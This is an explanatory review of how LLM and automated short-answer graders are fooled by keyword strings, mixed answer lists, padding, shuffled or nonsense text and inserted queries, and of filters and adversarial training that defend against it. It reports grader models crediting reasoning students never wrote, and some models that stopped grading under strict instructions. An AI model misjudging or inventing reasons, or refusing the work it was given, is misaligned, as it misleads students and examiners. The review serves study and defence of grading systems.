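In 2023, an early version of ChatGPT often passed wrong answers because they contained the right words. Later LLM graders have mostly done better. They reject most lists of rival answers and give little or no extra credit for padding, but they sometimes credit students with reasoning they never wrote.

Nguyen, Stec and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating ChatGPT's Decimal Skills and Feedback Generation in a Digital Learning Game*, used ChatGPT to mark 5,142 explanations that 117 fifth- and sixth-grade students wrote while playing a game that teaches decimals. After comparing two numbers, for example, a student had to explain how they knew which was bigger. ChatGPT passed 1,118 of the 4,142 explanations that human markers had judged wrong, a false positive rate of 27%. It failed 170 of the 1,000 correct ones.

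ChatGPT had the marking scheme, but it seemed to match words from the scheme instead of applying it. On questions about comparing numbers, it focused on words such as "bigger" and "smaller", and it passed "-0.9 is smaller than 0.6 because it is smaller", which is true but gives no reason. On questions about lining up numbers for addition, it tended to pass answers with words like "underneath", even if they didn't mention the decimal point or place values.

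The set-up may have made these mistakes more likely. The researchers told ChatGPT to reply with a single word, so it couldn't work through the marking scheme before deciding. The game also accepted any explanation of more than three words that included an expected keyword, and some students may have noticed this and written their explanations to pass that check.

### GPT-4 and the medical answers

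Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues gave GPT-4 some of the artificial answers they had used to test the medical scorer ACTA. GPT-4 passed 11% of the answers made of words from the patient description, 3% of the summaries and 1% of the lists that mixed a correct diagnosis with wrong ones. ACTA's pass rates followed the opposite order, rising from 6.1% for copied words to 43.5% for mixed lists.

These rates come from only 100 answers of each kind and are for the most successful of three prompts. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 6% to 19% for copied words, 1% to 8% for summaries and 0% to 5% for mixed lists. GPT-4's advantage on mixed lists is far too large to be due to chance, but its apparent disadvantage on copied words might be due to chance.

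The two graders probably differ because ACTA matches a list to a similar answer that has already been marked, often as correct, whereas GPT-4 was given the question. The question asks for the single most likely diagnosis, so GPT-4 could reject a list for naming several.

Having the question can make GPT-4 worse at grading answers made of copied words, because it can work out the diagnosis from the patient description and then treat that diagnosis as the student's. Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues read the reasons it gave for its mistakes. When it passed random words, it had used the question to predict the disease, although nothing in the answer was correct. It also passed the summary "man, 36, suffers sleepiness, ED, weight gain, hypertension" because these details fit the correct answer, "sleep study".

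GPT-4 was less accurate than ACTA on honest answers, marking 93 of 100 correctly. The study's other figures are consistent with GPT-4 failing five correct answers and passing two wrong ones, which would make its F1 about 0.94, compared with ACTA's 0.98. GPT-4 sometimes rejected a correct answer for a small misspelling, but it could accept a vague term such as "heart disease" when the question required a specific condition.

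### Giving several answers at once

Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, tested similar tactics with language models in the role of students. GPT-4.1 mini and a small Qwen model answered difficult questions from two benchmarks, GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro. Four models then marked the answers by comparing them with a reference answer. The researchers asked the "students" for ordinary answers of three or four sentences, and for three kinds of gamed answer:

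- a vague answer that included several possibilities if the model was unsure
- an answer with the correct option near the start and a contradictory one near the end
- a much longer answer, of 10 to 15 sentences.

The gamed answers usually scored lower on average than the ordinary ones. The main exception was Gemma-2-2B, the smallest marker, which inflated scores and sometimes passed every answer in a group.

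The result for vague answers is weaker evidence than it looks, because the instructions told the "students" to put fooling the marker ahead of being accurate. The vague answers may have scored lower only because fewer of them included the right answer. The contradictory answers are more like the mixed lists in the medical test, which all contained a correct diagnosis. The example in the instructions named Madrid as the capital of Spain, then mentioned Barcelona as if it were equally correct.

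Khatore and colleagues also compared right-or-wrong marking with a graded scale from 0 to 1. They counted an attack as successful if the gamed answer scored higher than the same model's ordinary answer. Vague answers to GPQA questions succeeded between 0% and 9% of the time with right-or-wrong marking and between 13% and 49% of the time with the graded scale. They conclude that right-or-wrong marking is more robust.

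This makes sense for lists of rival answers, because a grader could easily mark a list with one right item "partly correct". But the success rates exaggerate the difference, since a rise from 0.3 to 0.4 counts as a success on the graded scale, whereas right-or-wrong marking requires a jump from 0 to 1. When GPT-4.1 mini marked the Qwen model's answers on the graded scale, 42% to 49% of the vague answers beat the ordinary ones, yet the average score barely changed. Losses on other questions must have offset most of the gains.

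### Marks for reasoning the student never wrote

A more recent test found that Qwen 2.5-72B, a freely available model, also fills in the answer, as GPT-4 does. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) used the model to mark answers from SciEntsBank, giving it the question, a reference answer and grading instructions. They then replaced the students' answers with the single word "solution".

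Qwen rejected this answer 90.4% of the time, marked it partly correct 5% of the time, and marked it correct 4.6% of the time. On a question about the masses of the liquids in two cups, Qwen wrote that the student "correctly explains" that the masses would be the same because the concentrations were the same. That explanation probably came from the reference answer, since the student's answer was one word.

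"Solution" can be a heading for an answer or a chemistry term, so Qwen may have given it credit more often on questions about mixtures. If so, a list of well-chosen keywords could earn credit even more often, since it would give the model more to build an explanation from. Deng and colleagues didn't test such a list.

They did test answers that automatic synonym replacement had garbled. One student had correctly explained that topaz was the hardest mineral because none of the tools could scratch it. The garbled version included the phrase "none others them same materials", and Qwen marked it wrong. The mark is defensible for incoherent text, but Qwen's stated reason was that the student had named quartz, which the answer never mentioned. An LLM grader's explanation therefore does not always accurately describe what the student wrote.

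Qwen also scored some honest answers too high. With five labels, it often marked irrelevant answers as partly correct. Its accuracy was 57% with five labels and 76% with just "correct" and "incorrect". This fits Khatore and colleagues' finding that partial credit gives weak answers more room to gain.

*Overview of the Sensemaking Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 Lab* comes closest to testing shuffled answers. Three models rated answers to questions about a supplied text on a scale of 0 to 100. The researchers damaged some question-and-answer pairs by shuffling the answer's words or swapping in an unrelated source text, and reported combined results for the two kinds of damage.

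| Model | Average rating, original | Average rating, damaged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 66 | 13 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 83 | 33 |
| Mistral-7B | 62 | 55 |

The researchers noticed that models often give scores only near the two ends of a 0-to-100 scale. An average of 33 may therefore mean that about a third of the damaged answers got nearly full marks, not that each got a third of the marks. Other language models, not students, wrote most of the answers, and all three raters are small by current standards.

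At the same event, one team had to supply reference answers to its own questions and submitted unedited excerpts from the source text. Raters gave the excerpts an average score of 70, about the same as the 68 they gave to answers written by the team's other system, although the two sets of questions differed. The excerpts nearly always contained the relevant information but didn't pick out the part that answered the question. A student who copied the right paragraph from a reading passage might score just as well.

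### Question words in random text

A study of search engines gives a more worrying result. Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, asked nine LLMs to judge how relevant a passage was to a search query, from 0 ("irrelevant") to 3 ("perfectly relevant"). For each of 53 queries, they drew 100 random words from the Brown Corpus and inserted the query among them. The passages were nonsense, so each should have scored 0.

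With basic instructions, GPT-4 gave the top label to about 14 of these 53 passages (26%). Inserting the whole query fooled GPT-4 more often than scattering its words through the text, and GPT-4 made more mistakes when the random text was longer. GPT-4o, a later model, was highly resistant to both kinds of insertion.

The researchers also added queries to real passages on other subjects, which a human judge and the model had both already labelled irrelevant. All the models made more mistakes on these than on random text. GPT-4 gave most of the passages it misjudged a score of only 1 out of 3.

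The task resembles grading. The query is like an exam question, the passage is like an answer, and the 0 to 3 scale is common in school marking. A 3 requires the passage to contain "the exact answer", so giving a 3 to nonsense would be a serious mistake in either task.

A search query and a relevant passage normally share words, so a relevance judge has some reason to look for them, but repeating an exam question gives no evidence that a student can answer it. The models in this study also had no reference answer or marking scheme, either of which would have given them other things to look for. The 26% rate therefore probably overstates how well pasting the question would work with a properly instructed LLM grader. It doesn't indicate how well a keyword string would work, because keyword strings contain words from the answer and these passages contained only words from the query.

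The instructions made a large difference. Alaofi and colleagues found that GPT-4 was less easily fooled when the instructions told it to explain its reasoning before choosing a label, or broke the judgment into steps. It labelled 53% of genuine passages relevant with the basic instructions and 31% when it had to explain itself first, compared with 33% for human judges. This supports the suspicion that ChatGPT's one-word replies contributed to its mistakes on the decimal explanations.

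Measuring GPT-4's agreement with human judges did not reveal the problem. Even with the basic instructions, GPT-4 agreed with them about as well as human judges had agreed with one another in earlier research. Across all combinations of model and instructions, those that agreed better with human judges were usually harder to fool, but the correlation between agreement and how easily they were fooled was far from perfect, at −0.68.

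No More Marking is a company that uses AI to judge school writing. In *The black box of AI assessment*, Christodoulou and Wheadon report that its AI judges agree with humans on which of two pieces of writing is better 82% to 83% of the time, close to the 85% agreement between two humans. Christodoulou, the company's director of education, adds that she has looked for a way to game the AI judges and can't find one that works. She may be right, but the article doesn't describe a systematic test, and it concerns longer pieces of writing than short answers. People also see every piece of writing twice.

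Hiding instructions in an answer is a different problem from keyword gaming, because the student is trying to command the grader instead of imitating a good answer. Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026) examine it as a separate risk in *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*.

### A GPT-5 scorer and padded answers

The most recent models in these experiments are the GPT-5 models in Walsh and Ivan's scorer, which checks each answer for relevant behaviour and gives it a score from 1 to 5. The researchers padded 545 real answers, and also moved them to other questions and added spelling mistakes.

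They report effect sizes as Cohen's *d*, the average change in score divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

| Change to the answer | Average score | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 3.11 | – |
| Answer written twice | 2.82 | −0.24 |
| Added sentence naming the skill being tested | 3.09 | −0.01 |
| Added sentence restating the scenario | 3.12 | +0.01 |
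| Added stock phrase about being respectful | 3.28 | +0.16 |
| Answer moved to another question on the same skill | 2.38 | −0.62 |
| Answer moved to a question on a different skill | 1.69 | −1.33 |
| 30% of characters altered at random | 2.98 | −0.11 |
| 40% of characters altered | 2.24 | −0.70 |
| 50% of characters altered | 1.70 | −1.28 |

Adding a sentence that named the skill being tested, such as "collaboration," didn't help, though it is a reasonable imitation of keyword stuffing.

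Despite the large effect sizes, the scorer often gave off-topic answers more than the minimum score. It gave the minimum to only 35% of answers taken from a question on a different skill, and to 13% of those taken from another question on the same skill. On average, the same-skill answers kept about two-thirds of the marks they had earned above the minimum on their original question. A student could exploit this by memorising one good answer about collaboration and using it for every question on the subject.

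The scorer was very tolerant of spelling mistakes. With 30% of characters altered, the phrase "robust to spelling errors" became "rnobstOo speloiVg errgprs", yet scores hardly fell. They dropped sharply from 40% onwards, as the text became hard to distinguish from random letters. Older models that score answers by their runs of characters also tolerate misspellings, but some of them give high marks to random strings. Walsh and Ivan didn't submit completely random strings, so the scorer may still give gibberish some credit. Answers with half their characters altered averaged 1.70, well above the minimum.

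The padding experiments all added text to a real answer, so they don't show what happens when a student submits only a list such as "listen, compromise, respect, shared schedule". A model scoring collaborative behaviour could give that list credit. The gain from the stock phrase, though small, makes this worth testing, and Walsh and Ivan call for tests of such phrases without an accompanying answer.

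Both researchers work for Acuity Insights, which runs the assessment, and they developed the scorer themselves. They disclose this and report the unfavourable result for the stock phrase, but an independent group might have chosen tougher attacks. None of the studies covered here tested the leading models of late 2026, which are much more capable than GPT-4 or Qwen 2.5, on bare keyword strings or shuffled student answers.

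### How a marking scheme can invite keywords

An LLM grader may also accept a keyword string because its marking scheme gives marks for mentioning terms. Jade and Yartsev (2025), in *ChatGPT for Automated Grading of Short Answer Questions in Mechanical Ventilation*, compared ChatGPT's marks with a human expert's on 557 answers from a postgraduate medical course. For a question about the options for managing a patient, the scheme gave one mark for mentioning each of four: standard oxygen devices, high-flow nasal prongs, non-invasive ventilation and intubation.

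A student who just lists these four treatments has answered the question and isn't gaming it. But the scheme has no stated penalty for wrong options, so a student who lists every breathing treatment they can remember would also get full marks, without showing which ones suit the patient. A better grader wouldn't fix this, because a human who followed the scheme literally would award the same marks.

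Checklist questions were also the ones on which ChatGPT agreed best with the expert. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, they averaged 0.16, which is still poor. The other three types of question averaged between −0.25 and 0.02. Agreement was lowest on questions where students had to justify their choices and explain how the evidence supported them. A list of treatments should earn little on such questions, but ChatGPT's marks on them were also the least trustworthy. Jade and Yartsev didn't test gaming, so their study can't show how many marks a list would have earned.

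Changing a marking scheme to help an LLM apply it can also make it easier to game with keywords. *Using Large Language Models to Assign Partial Credit to Students' Explanations* (2024) compares a simple scheme for physics questions with a more detailed one written for the model. One item rewards students for showing that they could use the conservation of mechanical energy to solve the problem. The detailed version lists acceptable equations and adds that students could use terms such as "Energy" or "Mechanical Energy". This stops the model from being too strict with students who express the idea briefly, but read literally, it also gives credit to a student who writes only "energy".

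A marking scheme can instead give separate marks for facts and for the links between them. Zhao and Li had their LLM graders score each answer separately on whether it covers the right concepts, relates them correctly, gives complete reasoning, avoids contradictions and stays on the subject. A string such as "panda eat bamboo koala eucalyptus python" should score well on concepts and badly on relations and reasoning.

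The protection depends on how the scheme combines the five scores. If each is worth one mark and the grader adds them up, the pandas string could earn three out of five without explaining anything: one mark for concepts, one for staying on the subject and one for avoiding contradictions, since a list of nouns doesn't contradict anything. Capping the total when an answer states no correct relation would prevent this, but it would also penalise a correct one-word answer unless the developer applied the cap only to questions that require an explanation.

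Another obvious remedy is to tell the model to mark strictly, but this can make its marks much less accurate. Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026), in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, added a short "strict grader" instruction when testing 17 open models on computer science exams. The marks from 14 of them became too inaccurate to use, and three of the models stopped grading. The researchers traced these failures to two sentences that told the models to withhold credit. One of these, "never give partial credit", was enough to make two of three models stop grading. A strict tone was not the cause. Consistent with this, Khatore and colleagues also began their instructions by telling the model that it was a strict grader, but they let it give partial credit on the graded scale, and most of their models still produced usable marks.

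## Can a filter catch these answers before they are scored?

A filter can catch gibberish with few mistakes, but no study covered here shows one catching keyword strings in short answers without also flagging many honest answers. Most filters look for specific warning signs, such as unknown words or copied text, and a well-chosen keyword string may have none of them.

*Atypical Inputs in Educational Applications* (Yoon, Cahill and colleagues, 2018) describes three points at which a filter can work. It can check the raw text as soon as the student submits it. It can flag unusual values after the system has measured features of the answer, such as its vocabulary. It can also flag low-confidence scores after the answer has been scored. The exam board can then send a flagged answer to a human marker, report the score with a warning, or give no score.

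### Words the system doesn't recognise

Ding and colleagues tried two filters on their artificial answers and on real ASAP-SAS answers. They assumed that few students would risk cheating, so a teacher could check the flagged answers by hand if there weren't too many false alarms.

Their first filter measures the share of words in an answer that a spell checker doesn't recognise. They chose the cut-off that gave the highest average of the share of artificial answers caught and the share of real answers let through. At that cut-off, the filter wrongly flagged about 3.6% of real answers. They give the cut-off as 86% non-words, but the 86% may be the share of recognised words instead, because it would be surprising if 3.6% of real answers were that badly misspelled.

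This filter can't catch keyword strings, because they contain only real words. It can't detect shuffling either, since a shuffled answer has as many misspellings as the original. Of the 25 kinds of artificial answer, 14 are made of whole words. Ding and colleagues don't report results for each kind, but nearly everything the filter caught must have come from the other 11, which are made of characters.

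A similar check makes far fewer mistakes in Texas. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* (2024) describes the filters used on 9.7 million answers to the state's reading and writing tests. One measures how much of an answer, by length, consists of words found in the scoring engine's training answers. It flagged about 59,000 of 6.5 million short answers. On every question, expert markers gave zero to at least 99% of the flagged answers. The agency doesn't say what these answers looked like, so many may have come from students who had given up rather than students trying to fool the engine.

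### Text copied from the question

Texas also gives an essay zero if at least 80% of it exactly matches the reading passage, the question or the directions. In spring 2024, this rule applied to 3.9% of essays, or about 126,000. No human marks these essays, so the agency cannot tell how many deserved credit.

The agency doesn't apply the copying rule to short answers. It doesn't explain why, but a good short answer about a reading passage may consist mostly of a well-chosen quotation. The rule would suit the medical exam better. The patient description there leaves out the diagnosis, so the rule should catch most answers copied from the description and few honest ones. It would miss lists of rival diagnoses, the most successful way to game the medical scorers, because they contain nothing from the description.

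Another Texas filter gives zero to any answer that mainly repeats the same text. It seems a sensible precaution because repetition raised marks on several of the scorers that researchers have tested. The share of answers it caught rounds to 0.0% on every question, so either Texas students hardly ever try repetition or the filter misses most of it.

### Grammar and perplexity

To detect keyword strings and shuffled answers, a filter must check how the words fit together. One method labels each word as a noun, verb and so on, then looks for unlikely sequences. According to Yoon and colleagues, this can identify "banging on the keyboard". It might also catch a long run of nouns, but an honest student's notes, such as "more trials, same sample length", can look much the same. Yoon and colleagues add that programs that analyse grammar sometimes fail on language learners' writing.

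Another method uses a language model, which estimates the probability of each word in a text. Perplexity combines these probabilities into one number:

perplexity = (1 / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ))^(1/*n*)

Here, *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities of the *n* words. If every word has a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10, as if the model were choosing among ten equally likely words each time. Perplexity is higher when the model assigns lower probabilities to the words in a text.

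The simplest language model, a unigram model, gives each word a fixed probability based on how common it is. If "pandas" has a probability of 0.1, "eat" 0.05 and "bamboo" 0.2, their product is 0.001, so the perplexity is 10 regardless of the order of the words.

An order-sensitive model bases each probability on the words that came before. Suppose an answer starts with "pandas" with probability 0.5, "eat" follows "pandas" with probability 0.5, and "bamboo" follows "eat" with probability 0.5. Starting with "bamboo" has a probability of only 0.05, and "pandas" follows "bamboo" with a probability of 0.005. These numbers are invented, but they show what the two models can and can't distinguish:

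| Answer | Unigram perplexity | Order-sensitive perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Pandas eat bamboo | 10 | 2 |
| Bamboo pandas eat | 10 | 20 |
| Bamboo | 5 | 20 |

The order-sensitive model distinguishes the sentence from its shuffled version, but it rates the correct one-word answer as just as unlikely as the shuffled sentence. Training the model on real answers to the same question would help if many students had answered in one word, because "bamboo" would then be a more probable first word.

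Ding and colleagues' second filter used a unigram model trained on ASAP-SAS answers and flagged any answer with infinite perplexity. The model gave zero probability to any word missing from its training answers, and one such word made an answer's perplexity infinite, so the filter only checked for unfamiliar words. It caught more artificial answers than the spell-check filter, but it also flagged more than half of the real ones. A keyword string made only of words from the training answers would always pass.

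Developers can avoid infinite perplexity by giving unseen words a small probability. That should reduce false flags, but a unigram model would still give a shuffled answer the same perplexity as the original.

No study covered here has tested an order-sensitive language model as a filter for short answers. Such a filter would probably catch many shuffled answers, since Gupta and colleagues trained RoBERTa to recognise at least 95% of scrambled texts in other tasks. It would be less useful where honest answers are often bare phrases, as on the medical exam, and it would miss fluent sentences copied from the question.

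Exam boards may also want to use perplexity to look for AI-written text, a use that *Detection of AI-generated Essays in Writing Assessments* (2023) describes. Low perplexity is usually the warning sign there, because language models tend to choose likely words. A board that ran both checks would flag the most predictable answers as well as the most surprising ones, and could wrongly flag honest students for either.

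### A detector for BABEL essays

The most accurate filter in these studies detects essays from the BABEL generator, which produces grammatical nonsense. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, generated more than 100,000 of these essays for 100 questions from three exams. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them scores of 4 or 5 and didn't flag any.

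The researchers then collected real essays with similar e-rater scores. They trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to tell the two groups apart using the features e-rater already measured. It made no mistakes on 41,260 essays that weren't in its training data.

They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic to find out which features differed most. This statistic is 0 when two sets of values have the same distribution and 1 when they don't overlap. It was 1.00 for sophistication of vocabulary on all five writing tasks, and at least 0.97 for a measure of grammaticality based partly on a language model.

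The grammaticality result is the closest these studies come to testing an order-sensitive model on student writing. But BABEL's sentences are grammatical, so the measure probably detected strange combinations of rare words rather than unusual word order. A keyword string for a short answer uses the topic's ordinary vocabulary, so neither feature would necessarily expose it.

Cahill and colleagues also ran the detector on 434,656 essays from real exams. It flagged 90 of them according to their breakdown, although the abstract gives 76, which is the total for just one of the five tasks. Human markers had given 89 of the 90 the lowest score or judged them unscorable. One flagged essay reads as if someone had replaced words with poor synonyms, with "as takes after" apparently standing for "as follows". It may have been a memorised text, which Samant and colleagues built a separate detector to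 catch.

Perelman objects that the detector "solves a problem that does not exist", because no student could use BABEL in an exam. Cahill and colleagues partly agreed. They expected essays that mix some nonsense with reasonable writing to be harder to identify, and such essays are closer to what a student padding a partial answer would write.

They therefore tested a more general signal, semantic cohesion. Their program measures it by averaging the cosine between the vectors of every pair of content words in an essay. Depending on the task, BABEL essays averaged 0.092 to 0.096 and real essays 0.103 to 0.135. The two groups' scores hardly overlapped on four tasks but overlapped considerably on the fifth, in which students summarised two sources.

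This signal would probably be misleading for keyword strings. "Panda", "bamboo", "koala" and "eucalyptus" are closely related, so a list of them could appear more cohesive than an honest sentence. Shuffling the words doesn't change the signal, because it is an average over every pair of words. A filter could instead compare each sentence with the next, but short answers give it little to compare. In the four datasets that Haller and colleagues describe, the average answer length ranges from 10 to 42 words, and some answers are a single word.

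### Unusual answers and uncertain scores

Developers often look for answers that are unusual in any way, because exam data don't normally record which answers were attempts to cheat (*The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement*, 2024). This method can also flag honest answers that happen to be unusual.

E-rater's flags show how often this happens. Yoon and colleagues report the results for more than two million essays from an English proficiency exam, scored from 0 to 5:

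| Reason for the flag | Share of essays | Average final score |
|---|---|---|
| Human marker judged the essay unscorable | 0.47% | 0.04 |
| Program detected gibberish or another language | 0.02% | 0.96 |
| Essay too unlike the training essays | 0.95% | 2.65 |
| Part of the program reported unreliable output | 0.06% | 1.09 |

A human reads each essay first, so the gibberish filter checks only the essays that the human let through. The most common flag is for essays unlike the training data, and the essays it flagged earned more than half marks on average. Yoon and colleagues say this type of flag sometimes catches "perfectly reasonable essays" because its designers preferred to be cautious.

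Zhang, Chen and Ruan (2016), in *Evaluating the Advisory Flags and Machine Scoring Difficulty*, found that some of e-rater's flags were more consistent than others at identifying essays that the program and human markers would score differently. A board would therefore need to test each flag separately.

Texas sends human markers the answers on which its engine is least confident. On these short answers, the engine's score exactly matched the human mark 72.5% of the time on average, compared with 87.1% in a random sample. The filter finds answers that are hard to score, but it may miss keyword strings, because language models can be confident about text that makes no sense. RoBERTa, for example, was confident when Gupta and colleagues gave it scrambled sentences.

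Texas has also tried to train a filter on the labels that human markers give to unscorable answers. One of those labels is "Does not write in prose", which seems to cover keyword strings. But for most questions, the markers had labelled too few answers to train the filter. None of the engine's other filters checks whether an answer is written in prose.

### Detecting guesses across several attempts

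A filter can also look for gaming across a series of answers. In *Leveraging Natural Language Processing to Detect Gaming the System in Open-ended Questions*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2023) studied the decimals game from an earlier experiment in which ChatGPT had marked students' explanations. Students could keep trying until they passed the game's keyword check.

The researchers grouped all of a student's attempts at one question. A person read 480 of these groups, from 133 students, and labelled 30 as gaming. The typical sign was cycling through small changes, such as "It will be 7.1" and then "It will be 7.2". The researchers turned the text of each group into a vector and trained a small neural network to predict the labels.

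The detector's reported AUC is 0.815. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen gaming case a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The estimate is rough because each of the five test rounds had only about six gaming cases.

How many honest students a detector flags depends on where the developer sets the cut-off, so AUC alone doesn't show it. Suppose the suspicion scores of honest and gaming students form two bell curves of equal width. At an AUC of 0.815, a cut-off that flagged 3.6% of honest students would catch only about 30% of the gaming students. This is an illustration, as the researchers don't report how the scores are distributed.

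The detector also depends on comparing several attempts, so it cannot find a cycle of changes when a student submits a single keyword string in an exam.

### Why most flags can fall on honest students

When gaming is rare, even a good filter can flag more honest answers than gamed ones. Suppose 10 of 1,000 answers are keyword strings, and a filter catches nine of them. If it also flags 3.6% of the 990 honest answers, or about 36, then about four in five of the 45 flagged answers are honest.

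The proportion depends heavily on how common gaming is:

| Keyword strings per 1,000 answers | Caught | Honest answers flagged | Honest share of all flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 36 | 98% |
| 10 | 9 | 36 | 80% |
| 100 | 90 | 32 | 26% |

The example makes the filter look better than it may be, because it combines the 3.6% from Ding and colleagues' spell-check filter, which would catch hardly any keyword strings, with an assumed catch rate of 90%.

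False flags add up over an exam. If each honest answer has a 3.6% chance of being flagged and the chances are independent, a student who answers ten questions honestly has a 31% chance of at least one flag. In practice, the flags would be less evenly spread, and a poor speller might get several while most students got none.

How much harm this does depends on what happens to the flagged answers. Having a teacher read 45 answers instead of 1,000 saves a lot of work, and the 36 honest students lose nothing if the teacher marks them fairly. Giving all 45 answers zero would punish four honest students for every cheat. *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* argues that detection should aim to protect the validity of the scores, not to identify cheaters, which favours re-marking over punishment.

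A false flag can even help an honest student if the machine would have marked the answer inaccurately. Yoon and colleagues tested a filter for spoken English practice tests, which flagged 77 of 1,775 recordings that human markers could score. The machine's scores for these 77 differed from the human scores by an average of 0.83 marks on a scale of 1 to 4, compared with 0.48 for the recordings the filter let through. But no human marked this practice test in normal use, so students with flagged recordings would have received no score.

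In the same study, adding a rule to make the filter stricter raised the share of unscorable recordings it caught from 80% to 90%, but lowered the share of its flags that were correct from 83% to 66%.

### Who is wrongly flagged?

Several of these signals could wrongly flag second-language writers, who may misspell more words and use less common grammar. Any check for complete sentences could also flag students who write in note form. Whether flagging them is a mistake depends on the exam, since some markers accept notes and others require prose.

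None of the studies reports how often a filter wrongly flags each group of students. The nearest evidence is from the BABEL detector, which flagged about 31 in 100,000 essays on the two tasks from an English proficiency exam and about 1 in 100,000 on the three tasks from exams for graduate study and teacher training. Nearly all the flagged essays had very low human marks, so few of the students lost marks they had earned. The comparison is also between exams, not between groups taking the same exam.

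In the Texas results, the filter for unfamiliar words flagged 3.5% of third-graders' answers to the two-point reading questions and 0.8% of tenth-graders'. Experts gave zero to about 99% or more of the flagged answers in both grades, so the younger children seem to have written more unscorable answers rather than been wrongly flagged more often. The copying rule also applied to more of the younger children's essays, with 5.4% in third grade and 6.1% in fourth, compared with 3.6% in tenth. Nobody marked those essays by hand, so it isn't clear whether the rule treated younger children unfairly.

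The Texas Education Agency checks whether its engine agrees with human markers equally well for different groups, including students still learning English, who wrote about 23% of the answers in the random sample. But it removes flagged answers before the comparison, so an engine could pass even if its filters wrongly gave zero to far more English learners than other students. Reporting flag rates for each group, and having people mark a random sample of the automatic zeros, would show whether that happens.

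## Can the scorer itself be trained to reject them?

Training can teach a scorer to reject most gaming answers of the kinds in its training data, often with little loss of accuracy on honest answers. It protects much less reliably against other kinds. When researchers retrained the medical scorer ACTA on two gaming strategies and tested it on a third, it resisted summaries and mixed lists far better than before, but not words copied from the question.

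### Removing the features that gaming exploits

A developer can start by changing the information the scorer uses. Ding and colleagues removed single words and runs of characters from their n-gram model, leaving only answer length and runs of two to five words. The new model rejected all the artificial answers of most types. The main exception was answers built from word n-grams, of which it accepted fewer than 40%.

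The toy pandas scorer shows why this works and its drawback. Suppose it now uses only its weights for word pairs: "eat bamboo" 1.0, "pandas eat" 0.6, "pandas like" 0.2, "to eat" 0.2 and "like to" 0.1. An answer needs a score of at least 1.0 to pass.

| Answer | Score from word pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pandas like to eat bamboo | 1.5 | Pass |
| Bamboo Pandas eat like to | 0.7 | Fail |
| Banana bamboo mango | 0.0 | Fail |
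| Bamboo | 0.0 | Fail |
| Pandas like to eat bambboo | 0.5 | Fail |

The shuffled answer and the list of guesses now fail, but so do two honest, correct answers. "Bamboo" is a single word, so it contains no pairs, and the misspelling in the last answer breaks the most valuable pair. In a longer answer, one misspelled word can break up to 14 of the runs that Ding and colleagues' reduced model used: two pairs, three three-word runs, four four-word runs and five five-word runs. A student who misspells every tenth word could lose most of the credit for a good answer.

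Ding and colleagues point out that a developer willing to fail students who misspell can easily build a scorer that rejects almost all artificial answers. Correcting the spelling before scoring might avoid failing those students, but the researchers didn't test that.

Their neural network benefited less. Removing its character input raised its rejection rate by about 15% on character strings and random words, but the network remained very vulnerable to most types of artificial answer.

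Ding and colleagues also tried adding grammatical features to the n-gram model. A dependency is a grammatical link between two words, such as the link between "specialist" and "species" in "specialist species". Adding the 1,000 most frequent dependencies in the training answers raised the model's average rejection rate by less than two points. The gain was smallest for GPT-2 text, which is already grammatical. Adding runs of word classes, such as "adjective noun", didn't help, and made the model worse at rejecting some text built from general English.

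These features probably did so little because the old ones still gave a keyword string the same credit for its words, and because the training answers still included few or no examples of nonsense marked zero.

### Adding gaming answers to the training data

Adversarial training supplies the missing examples. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. The developer chooses one or more gaming methods and generates answers with them.
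2. The developer labels all of these answers wrong, usually without having anyone read them.
3. Some of the artificial answers go into the training data with the human-marked ones, and the developer keeps the rest for testing.
4. The scorer trains on the combined data in the normal way.
5. The developer tests it on real answers, on the artificial answers kept back, and ideally on a type of gaming that was not in the training data.

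The real answers in the last step show whether the scorer is just giving everyone more zeros.

Ding and colleagues added 1,000 artificial answers to the n-gram model's training data, trying different types. Shuffled answers worked better than any other change they made to the scorer. The model then rejected most of the artificial answers, with the smallest loss of agreement with human markers on real ones. Training on shuffled answers also raised the average rejection rate across all the types they tested, so it helped against more than shuffling.

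Shuffled answers are probably good training examples because they differ from correct answers only in word order. Single-word weights can't separate the two, so the scorer has to shift credit to runs of words, which also lowers the score for a list of nouns. Shuffled answers also keep the students' spelling mistakes, so misspellings are equally common in the good and bad versions, and training doesn't push the scorer to penalise them the way random character strings would.

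The scorer was still vulnerable after this training, and its agreement with human markers fell slightly, possibly because the training added so many answers scored zero. ASAP-SAS has about 1,700 training answers per question, so if the model for each question received all 1,000 artificial answers, they made up more than a third of its training data. Ding and colleagues reported adversarial training only for the n-gram model and left further work on neural scorers for later.

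### Retraining the medical scorer

Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues applied the same method to ACTA in two experiments. In the first, they put 70% of the artificial answers from all three strategies into the training data and tested ACTA on the other 30%. In the second, they trained it on answers from two strategies and tested it on answers from the third.

They also fine-tuned four other versions of BERT, already trained on medical or scientific text, and combined them with ACTA by majority vote and, separately, by ridge regression. Ridge regression gives each input a weight, chosen to fit the training labels while keeping the weights small. The table shows the percentage of artificial answers marked correct.

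| Artificial answer | Before retraining | All three strategies in training | This strategy held out | Held out, majority vote | Held out, ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words from the patient description | 6.1% | 1.7% | 6.7% | 5.3% | 4.0% |
| ChatGPT summary | 18.9% | 3.6% | 4.0% | 3.3% | 2.9% |
| Correct answer mixed with wrong ones | 43.5% | 4.1% | 6.7% | 7.6% | 6.8% |

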